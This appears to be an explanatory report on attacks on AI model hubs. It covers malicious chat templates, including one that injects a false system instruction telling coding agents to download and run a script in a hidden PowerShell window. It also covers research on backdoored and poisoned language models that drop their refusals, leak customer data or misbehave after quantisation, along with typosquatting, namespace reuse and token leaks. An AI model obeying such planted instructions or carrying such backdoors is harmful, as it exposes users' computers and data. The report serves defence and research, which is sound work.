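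**Two models carried a Windows program.** An account called Mir2k published them as "uncensored" versions of known models, meant to refuse fewer requests. The program was at the end of each file, after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of every block of weights, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those blocks, so the models worked normally. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with extra data at the end, because it requires the listed blocks to fill the file exactly.

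Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows tool for typed commands. If the user ran the command, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it.

The program, called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could copy passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes and the screen, used the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. The German site KIberblick warned in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that users should not stop the program themselves, because it marked itself as essential to Windows and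 ending it would crash the computer.

Infection required a copy of the model with the new template and a user who ran the printed command on a Windows computer, so loading the model was not enough. Someone who had downloaded the model before 26 November had the hidden program on their disk but not the template that activated it. Some users probably would have run the command, since people often paste in commands from language models without fully understanding them. But the command appeared at the start of every answer, whatever the question, which should have made many of them suspicious.

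**Three models targeted coding agents.** An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for security work, with no program hidden in the files. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the models' chat template added a false system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window.

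Here the user did not have to copy anything, but the model had to follow the instruction while running in an agent that could use PowerShell and had permission to run the command. If the agent asked for approval first, the user could have stopped it. The script also had to be available. Malspark could not obtain a copy, so nobody has reported what the script would have done.

A user could have avoided both sets of instructions by replacing the template in the file with one they had read. ThreatRoundup recommends this and notes that llama.cpp has an option for it. The Windows program would still have been in the Mir2k files, but nothing would have prompted the user to extract it. Switching to safetensors would not have removed the danger from templates, because models in that format usually come with a template too, in a separate file.

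By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads, of which 1,946 were of Mir2k's models and 482 of timdedid's. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small, although the title of Düzgün's article suggests 2,428 victims. One person may download a model several times, some of the Mir2k downloads came before the template changed, and no download led to an infection without the further steps.

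Hugging Face disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaking its content rules. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the total had risen to 2,807 downloads by then. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama was still offering a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads. KIberblick checked the file's hash without downloading the model, and it matched the hash of a malicious file in Malspark's report.

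## Can weights or training data be harmful with no hidden code?

A model can do harm through its answers alone. Someone who controls the weights can make it give false information, write insecure code or leak a user's details, and a scanner for malicious code will find nothing because the repository contains none. Attackers can edit the weights directly, train the model to misbehave when it meets a trigger, add a hidden branch to its calculations, or prepare weights that turn harmful only when a user compresses them. They can also publish a poisoned dataset and wait for someone else to train on it.

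### Edited facts

In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they made the change and then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled EleutherAI's.

Huynh and Hardouin used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method researchers had developed to change single facts in a model without retraining it. When a language model processes the name of a person or event, some of its middle layers turn an internal representation of that name into associated facts. ROME calculates a small correction to the weights of one of these layers. After this edit, the representation of the first man on the moon leads to Gagarin, while those of other subjects lead to almost the same facts as before. They only had to supply the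 subject, the sentence and the new answer.

They ran both versions of the model on ToxiGen, which measures how models handle toxic language, to see whether a standard test would reveal the edit. The scores differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history, and one question about the moon would have exposed the change. But nobody can test a model on every fact, and the attacker chooses which one to change.

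The edit had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done.

### Trained backdoors

To build a backdoor, an attacker trains the model to give the harmful response on examples that contain the trigger and a normal response on examples that don't. The normal examples stop the harmful behaviour from spreading to ordinary prompts, where a user might notice it.

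Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

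The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further for a particular purpose). They taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

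Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. The finding matters more for honest developers who train on text from strangers than for a malicious publisher on a hub, who controls all of the training and can use as many poisoned examples as necessary.

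Backdoors can make a model produce coherent text as well as gibberish. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) demonstrated backdoored models that recite a chosen text of up to 10,000 characters, which is long enough for a working program. The trigger can be a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, as in earlier work described in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). It can also be an ordinary topic. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and normally about everything else. A user who saw one hostile answer might take it for the model's opinion.

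Inspecting a model's internals may not help a reviewer much. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and contain backdoors that switch their output language when triggered. The parts of the network that process the triggers overlapped substantially with the parts that normally determine the output language, so a reviewer could not simply remove the backdoor as a separate component.

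### Backdoors in the computation graph

A computation graph lists a model's operations and the order in which they run. The Transformers library normally builds this graph from its own code, but formats such as ONNX, which developers use to move models between frameworks, store the graph in the model file with the weights. An attacker can therefore add operations to the file without training the model.

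Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added a backdoor to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the numbers passed between its layers. The average difference between the two sets gave them a direction in those numbers associated with refusing a request. They then added a branch to each model's computational graph that checks the prompt for a secret phrase and, if it finds it, shifts the numbers so that the model stops refusing.

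Before the change, both models refused every harmful request in the test. With the secret phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% of the requests and Llama with 70%. The extra operations slowed the models by 1.2%. Users who don't know the phrase would see the usual answers, so the main victim would be a company that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals.

All the added operations are standard ONNX operations, so a scanner that looks for system commands won't detect them, and a check that covers only the weights will miss the change too. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph and comparing it with a public register of trusted versions. That would work for a copy of a well-known model, but a new model has no trusted version to compare with. A reviewer can still inspect the graph for unexpected branches, which is easier than finding a rule spread across billions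 of weights. The security company JFrog already treats such graphs as a separate category of threat in *ONNX-BACKDOOR*.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, so an attacker can make small changes to the original model without changing the quantised one.

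In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) exploited the rounding of weights to attack GGUF models. They first trained a model to misbehave and estimated how far each weight could move while probably still rounding to the same value. They then trained the model to behave well, keeping the weights within those limits. The full-precision model passed tests, but the harmful behaviour returned when someone converted it to GGUF.

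The estimates did not have to be exact. GGUF's most popular methods choose the rounding scale for a whole block of weights together, so changing one weight can affect how others round. In the researchers' tests, around 80% of the weights still rounded to the same value, which was enough for the attack to work.

They tested three models, nine GGUF formats and three kinds of harm. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, prepared so that all nine formats would trigger the behaviour, were:

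| Measure | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, in the nine GGUF formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 100% | 11–44% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21–32% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 24–86% |

At full precision the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might have preferred it. A third party who converts the model to GGUF may pass on the harmful behaviour without meaning to.

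Users can partly protect themselves by testing the compressed file they will run, but this finds only the behaviour they think to test. Egashira and colleagues also tried adding a little random noise to the weights before compression, which disturbs the attacker's carefully chosen values. The noise restored the original level of code security, but the best amount was ten times greater for a small Qwen model than for Llama, and too much noise made the models less capable.

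### Poisoned datasets

A downloaded fine-tuning dataset usually consists of rows that pair an input with a desired response. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each response more likely after its input. If an attacker has added rows that pair a trigger with a harmful response, training also makes that response more likely after the trigger.

The file format offers no protection against poisoned data. A plain text file or a simple table may be unable to run code, but a poisoned row can still be correctly formatted, so the developer has to judge the content, often across tens of thousands of examples.

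In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data for agents that handle customer service for an online shop. Adding 100 poisoned examples to a clean dataset of about 4,000 recorded examples made the agent send private information to the attacker's server in 97% of the tasks that contained the trigger. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, and worked about 1% of the time with 80. The poisoned agents completed roughly as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who measured only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

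The researchers then checked whether four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe text, could find the poisoned rows. On the shop data, the most sensitive one caught 7.8% of them and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean rows, mainly because customer service records are full of addresses and card numbers. Sending a customer's details to a server can be normal in this work, and the guardrail models had no information about which server was the wrong one. A developer who listed every web address in the dataset would probably have spotted this attack, but that check wouldn't find rows that train a model to write insecure code.

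Even an honest publisher can release poisoned data. Developers often collect training examples by recording a capable "teacher" agent as it browses websites. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of the pages. The teacher followed them, and its recorded actions became training examples for a smaller model. This training raised the rate at which the smaller model obeyed the hidden instructions from 41% to about 92%. One guardrail model caught 69% of these poisoned examples, a much higher share than in the shop data, but several hundred would still have remained in the dataset.

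Reading every row of a dataset might not be enough to find harmful training data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) presents an indirect method for teaching a model a secret response to a secret prompt. Souly and colleagues note in their review of it that neither the prompt nor the response has to appear in the training text. Dataset owners can also use the method legitimately, by giving a model the secret prompt to test whether someone trained it on their data.

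### Do backdoors survive further training?

Most people who build on a public model fine-tune it, and many then publish the result. If a backdoor in the original model survives fine-tuning, it can spread to many other models whose publishers don't know about it.

Boisvert and colleagues started with heavily poisoned agents and fine-tuned them on up to 5,000 clean examples from customer service and general tool use. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. In agents that browse the web, it worked every time, even after training on a clean version of the originally poisoned dataset. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The agents' task completion rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the training pushes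 the model to change its response to the trigger.

Further training can weaken or remove other backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned models on clean text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three backdoors in an image classifier for German traffic signs after it was fine-tuned on Belgian ones. A backdoor that the researchers had put into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the new data, and one from poisoned training data faded slowly. The third, built into the network's structure, remained.

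Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its structure, so graph backdoors should be especially persistent. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) found that one survived further training in a network that identifies people in images. Their company, HiddenLayer, has said that this persistence also puts large general-purpose models at risk. That may be true, but Schulz and colleagues did not test further training on their two language models.

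*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reviews backdoors in image models that stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the published model. Testing the downloaded model would not reveal such a backdoor, so developers also need to test the model after fine-tuning it.

People also merge models by averaging their weights. Averaging could dilute a backdoor or carry it into the new model, depending on how heavily the poisoned model counts in the average and how strong its backdoor is, so it would be unsafe to rely on merging to remove one. Model cards would also be unreliable for identifying which other models are affected.

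### How well does detection work?

The most promising test for an unknown trigger comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner around the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and generates 510 texts with different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
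2. It searches these texts for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the question, its answers may become unusually predictable, and they may differ sharply from its normal answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

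The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy of the model. It also doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single piece did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is promising, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time, and on a hub with 3 million models it would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

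The results also depend on the kind of backdoor. The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the model has memorised it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner can search without knowing what harm the backdoor causes, but its last step needs a way to measure that harm. The researchers used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. A backdoor that subtly slanted the model's political answers would need a different measure.

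A backdoor's trigger can be a topic or a tone. In a later experiment, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the scanner's starting assumption, but the later steps can't find a trigger that the first step doesn't produce.

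Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for. Their best simple method tried about 24,000 short pieces of text and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the test was generous because the researchers had put the real trigger in the list. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never recovered the real one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get past a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor.

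The models with backdoors had some other warning signs. Many were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some scored up to 10 percentage points differently from clean versions on a test of truthfulness. These signs justify a closer look, but a badly trained model could show them too. Boisvert and colleagues had a similar problem with a method that monitors a model's internal activity. It detected every attack on their agents, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks.

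Even researchers who know exactly which harmful action to look for struggle to find the situation that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to the trigger. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### No confirmed attack outside research

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious attack through altered weights or poisoned training data on a model hub. The known examples on Hugging Face come from researchers. They include PoisonGPT and two backdoored models, both with "backdoor" in their names, that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded for their tests. The criminals behind the ARTEX and Malspark cases relied on Python files, chat templates and hidden programs.

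Attackers may have had little reason to try anything harder than malicious code, which can steal passwords within seconds of a model being loaded. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if someone puts the model to use and the trigger then reaches it. This would suit a patient attacker who wants to influence a particular company's software or the answers that many people read. Such an attacker would also be the most likely to avoid the fixed triggers and repeated sentences that current detectors find best, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the hubs contain no backdoored models.

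## How do attackers lead users to the wrong repository?

On Hugging Face, attackers have mostly gotten users to load harmful models by imitating models that people already want. They could also take over a name that its owner has given up, so that existing code loads their files, or register a name that a language model has made up.

### Look-alike names

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one. Attackers can do this because package registries and model hubs let anyone register an unclaimed name (*TypoSmart*, 2025).

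On Hugging Face, only the whole address has to be unique. To imitate Google's language model `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`, an attacker could register a namespace that looks like `google-bert`, or publish another `bert-base-uncased` under an unrelated account. The second method needs no misspelling, and the copy doesn't stand out because many honest users publish their own conversions and fine-tuned versions under names close to the original. The ARTEX agent's fake Llama model looked like one of these. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes a bolder approach, registering an organisation under a known company's name, or one very like it, to exploit the company's reputation.

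In 2025 researchers searched Hugging Face for typosquatting. They compared models with the 100 most downloaded ones and datasets with the 100 that were trending most, and also looked for organisations that imitated others:

| | Examined | Look-alikes found | Share that seemed suspicious or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, based on a sample |
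| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% |

The researchers called all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", mostly because their names resembled those of popular models. About 164 of them had suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is a weaker finding than confirmed malware. The search could have missed attacks because it compared models only with the 100 most popular. An attacker can imitate a new release and exploit public interest in it before the real model has enough downloads to appear on such a list.

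### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The account's name sounded plausible without misspelling OpenAI's, since OpenAI calls its open language models gpt-oss.

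According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac. The attack needed neither a pickle file nor `trust_remote_code`, because users started the program themselves.

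The Python file printed fake training results to look like a real loader, while a function named as if it checked files fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The attacker could change that command without altering the repository. On Linux and Macs, this step failed without an error message. On Windows, it led to a program that collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

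HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it. Changing passwords would not be enough, because an attacker with stolen cookies can get into an account that is already logged in, even if it requires a second login step.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that both numbers were almost certainly inflated. The evidence for the likes is strong, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns, either a first name and surname with three digits or an adjective and noun with four. The evidence for the downloads is less direct, but they averaged nearly four per second, a high rate for a specialised tool from an unknown account. Real users probably made up a small part of the total, though nobody has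 published an estimate.

A fake count can attract real victims because the trending list shows a repository to people who never searched for it. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed `anthfu`, an account that had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These repositories were named after versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models, and contained a nearly identical loader. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attacker's servers had distributed malware connected to an earlier typosquatting attack on npm, which suggests but does not prove that the same people carried out both attacks.

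Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case examined in March 2026 was a single upload with 108 downloads. In October, Pluto Security reported a much larger campaign of 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts. Antipov (2026) described Pluto's findings for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

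The campaign began in September. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who ran models on servers managed with Xinference or GPUStack. These servers have the graphics processors that cryptocurrency mining needs. Like the ARTEX models, the repositories relied on `trust_remote_code`.

The most downloaded repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed other people's miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so the attacker might still have had access after the miner was deleted.

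Pluto found the first repositories through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after Pluto complained, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container and take over the server running it. By the time Pluto published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but another account was still offering a copy.

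By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers, but it did see nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. The attacker may have used other wallets, but this sum would be surprisingly small if tens of thousands of powerful servers had mined for long.

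Other attackers use Hugging Face to reach people who are not looking for a model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) reported 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake cheats for computer games. One of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. These attackers needed only web pages on sites that people trust, so they did not have to provide a working model or imitate a known one.

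### Names that change hands

A user who typed the right name years ago may still load the wrong model today. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described this problem as "Model Namespace Reuse". Its fictional example is an organisation called DentalAI, which publishes `toothfAIry`, a model that finds cavities in dental images:

1. Developers write `DentalAI/toothfAIry` into their programs, and the programs fetch the model from Hugging Face by that name.
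2. DentalAI deletes its account. Hugging Face makes the name available again.
3. An attacker registers `DentalAI` and uploads a malicious model called `toothfAIry`.
4. The developers' programs ask for the same name as before and receive the attacker's files.

Between the second and third steps, the programs stop working because Hugging Face reports that the model does not exist. This gives the developers a chance to notice the problem, but some might wait for the model to return and then mistake the attacker's upload for a fix.

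Users get no such warning when a model is transferred. Suppose another organisation, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old address to `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`, so existing programs keep working without changes. If DentalAI's old account is later deleted, an attacker can register its name and create a repository at the old address. The new repository takes priority over the redirect, so the programs switch to the malicious model without any downtime. SC Media noted that this makes the attack less likely to raise suspicion.

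Unit 42 tested the method on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models. The first was Google's Vertex AI, which lists models that Google has checked and marked as ready to use. The researchers found several listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they started the model from Google's catalogue, the service fetched their version, and the reverse shell gave them access to the container running it. That container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

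The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint (the running service through which a customer uses a model) and so gained a foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the payload from both models after the tests.

Customers of these services could have received an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face. Google marked models that it had once checked, but its service still fetched the files by name. Unit 42 also found names that an attacker could have claimed among the Hugging Face models on Kaggle and in thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known. Unit 42 carried out the takeovers itself as demonstrations, so the findings don't show how often criminals have used the method.

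The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers' accounts no longer exist and stops customers from starting them. This removes most of the risk, but an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might escape the daily scan, unless Google also checks whether the owner has changed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reported that the researchers had also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described a new safeguard only at Google. Unit 42 warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone remained at risk.

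### Names invented by language models

Language models sometimes recommend software that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, people who follow the advice will install the attacker's program. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting" (AI Incident Database, *Bar Lanyado*).

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if language models produce it repeatedly. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* recounts how Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, asked several language models 2,500 programming questions. Lanyado found 215 invented package names that every model had produced. One name that kept appearing was `huggingface-cli`, in the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face did have a command-line tool with that name, but it was part of the package `huggingface_hub`.

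Lanyado uploaded an empty, harmless package called `huggingface-cli` to PyPI. Automated systems also download new packages, so he uploaded a second one with a meaningless name to see how many downloads a package would get without being recommended. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads of `huggingface-cli` between December 2023 and March 2024, while Willison reports 30,000 in three months.

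Neither number measures how many people had followed a language model's advice, and some had probably followed Alibaba's installation instructions instead. By February 2024, the instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included installing Lanyado's package, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. An invented name can therefore spread through ordinary documentation to people who never consulted a language model.

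The experiment involved a software package, but a language model that writes code to load a model could generate a nonexistent repository address in the same way. If nobody has registered the address, the load fails and the user learns of the mistake. If an attacker has registered it, the user gets no such warning. A coding agent may be at greater risk than a person, since it can write and run the load call before anyone has looked at the name.

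### Verified accounts, reserved names and download counts

Users could avoid many fakes by checking who owns an account. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified and can link an organisation to a web domain. A linked domain is better evidence than a name, because anyone can quickly register a name like `Open-OSS`, while an email address at openai.com is much harder to get.

A verified mark on a publisher's account helps only if someone looks at it. Programs that load a model by name don't check it, and many honest publishers don't have one, so users get used to loading models from unverified accounts. The mark also doesn't show that the files are safe, since an attacker who steals a verified account can upload malicious files under the same mark.

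Hugging Face could reserve the names of well-known organisations in advance, but in May 2025, at least, this protection had gaps. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, did not know who controlled `debian` on Hugging Face. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) told other Debian members about contacting the company and creating a temporary organisation called `DebianOrg`. As Kastner understood it, Hugging Face would eventually add users with debian.org addresses automatically. Kastner could not join the existing `debian` account and concluded that it was not connected to the project's domain. To claim the name, the project had to notice the problem and ask Hugging Face.

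Reserving the names of deleted accounts would be a more direct defence against namespace reuse. If Hugging Face never released them, old programs would fail instead of loading a stranger's model. The drawback would be small, since a newcomer might have to choose another name. The company could make this less common by reserving only the names of accounts whose models other people had used. Permanent reservation would not stop look-alikes, however, because the attacker registers a new name.

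Registries can search for look-alikes automatically, but many similar names are innocent, and too many false alarms waste reviewers' time. *TypoSmart* reports 70.4% fewer false alarms than earlier work, and a company using the system helped to get 3,658 typosquatting packages removed in one month. These results suggest that such searches are practical on a large scale. They would be less effective against someone who reuses a model's exact name under a new account, as the creator of the fake Privacy Filter did, because many honest copies also keep the original name.

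Download counts are poor evidence that a repository is safe. An attacker can write a program that downloads the same files over and over, and the case of the fake Privacy Filter suggests that this is enough to put a repository at the top of the trending list. Even without manipulation, the count includes downloads by automated systems that fetch a model every time they start. Users should still be suspicious of a supposedly famous model with a low count. It is safer to follow the link to the repository from the developer's own website.

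### What a pinned call fetches

Revision pinning protects against names that change hands. Suppose a developer reviews `DentalAI/toothfAIry` and notes the hash of its current commit. One program then loads the model by name alone. Another gives the same name and passes the hash as the `revision`. If neither has a saved copy of the files, this is what each should receive:

| What has happened to the name | Call without a revision | Call pinned to the reviewed commit |
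|---|---|---|
| DentalAI still owns it | DentalAI's newest version | The reviewed version |
| DentalAI has deleted its account | An error | An error |
| DentalAI has transferred the model, and the redirect still works | Dentalligence's newest version | The reviewed version |
| An attacker has registered the name and uploaded new files | The attacker's version | An error |
| An attacker has done this and also copied the original commits | The attacker's version | The reviewed version |

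In the fourth case, the call pinned to a commit hash fails because the attacker's repository doesn't contain that commit. An attacker who kept a copy of the original repository could upload its old commits, but the pinned call would then return the harmless files the developer had reviewed.

The developer has to pin the full commit hash. A branch name or a version label such as "v1.0" gives no protection, because the new owner can create one with the same name. The pin covers only the repository named in the call, so if that model loads a base model or code from a second repository, the developer has to pin the second one as well.

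Pinning also helps when the owner stays the same but the files change. In the Mir2k case, which Düzgün describes as planting first and arming later, a user who had pinned the first version of a model would not have received the malicious template.

Pinning the fake Privacy Filter to one commit would only have kept users on a harmful version. Even that version's behaviour could have changed, because its loader fetched commands from another site. Pinning doesn't help with a repository under an invented name either, because there was never a trustworthy commit to pin.

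For important systems, Unit 42 recommends checking a model and then keeping a copy in storage the company controls. If the publisher deletes the account, a pinned call to Hugging Face would fail, but the copy would still be available. Before companies can pin or copy models, they need to find the model names already in their code. Unit 42 advises searching comments and default settings as well as load calls. It also found reusable names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks.

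## What can an attacker do with a stolen publisher account?

An attacker who controls a publisher's account can put harmful files at the address that programs already load from, so they don't need a misleading name. The files appear beside the publisher's verified mark and download count. The attacker may not need the password, because an access token with write permission is enough to upload files.

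### What a password or token allows

With a write token, an attacker can replace the weights with a malicious pickle file or a backdoored model. They can also add Python files and point the configuration to them, or put instructions in the chat template. These changes are probably harder to notice because the weights stay the same. The attacker can also rewrite the model card, for example to tell users to switch on `trust_remote_code`. If the token covers a whole organisation, the attacker can publish new models under its name.

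An attacker with a read token can't change anything, but may be able to download private models and datasets. Companies use private repositories for unreleased models and models trained on confidential data. Copying these files doesn't alter them, so the publisher may never suspect a theft.

A stolen password lets an attacker do more than most stolen tokens would. An attacker who logs in as the publisher can create new tokens and, if the publisher administers an organisation, add members to it. If the publisher revokes only the token they know about, the attacker may still have another.

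### How quickly users receive the change

Unless the load call pins a revision, Transformers normally checks for a newer commit even when the model is already on the user's disk, and downloads any changed files. A company's server that restarts an hour after the attack will therefore load the attacker's version without anyone there deciding to update it.

When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models from many companies, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them (*Incident Report*, 2026). People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was latest. The share may be higher for models, which are less convenient to pin to a specific version.

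PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI removed them within hours. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let urgent ones through. A team that uses public models could likewise wait a few days before moving to a new commit.

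### How tokens leak

Developers often paste a token into a program and leave it there when they publish the program. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how Lasso Security searched for such tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023. Hugging Face tokens start with a known prefix, but GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results for that prefix. Lanyado got around the limit by running a separate search for each possible pair of letters after the prefix. He then sent every token to a Hugging Face service that returns the owner's name, organisations and permissions if the token still works.

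Lanyado found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. Lanyado could have altered Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, all of which had millions of downloads. To prove that he could write to Meta's account, he created an empty repository there called `test`. He could also have changed 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, and read more than 10,000 private models.

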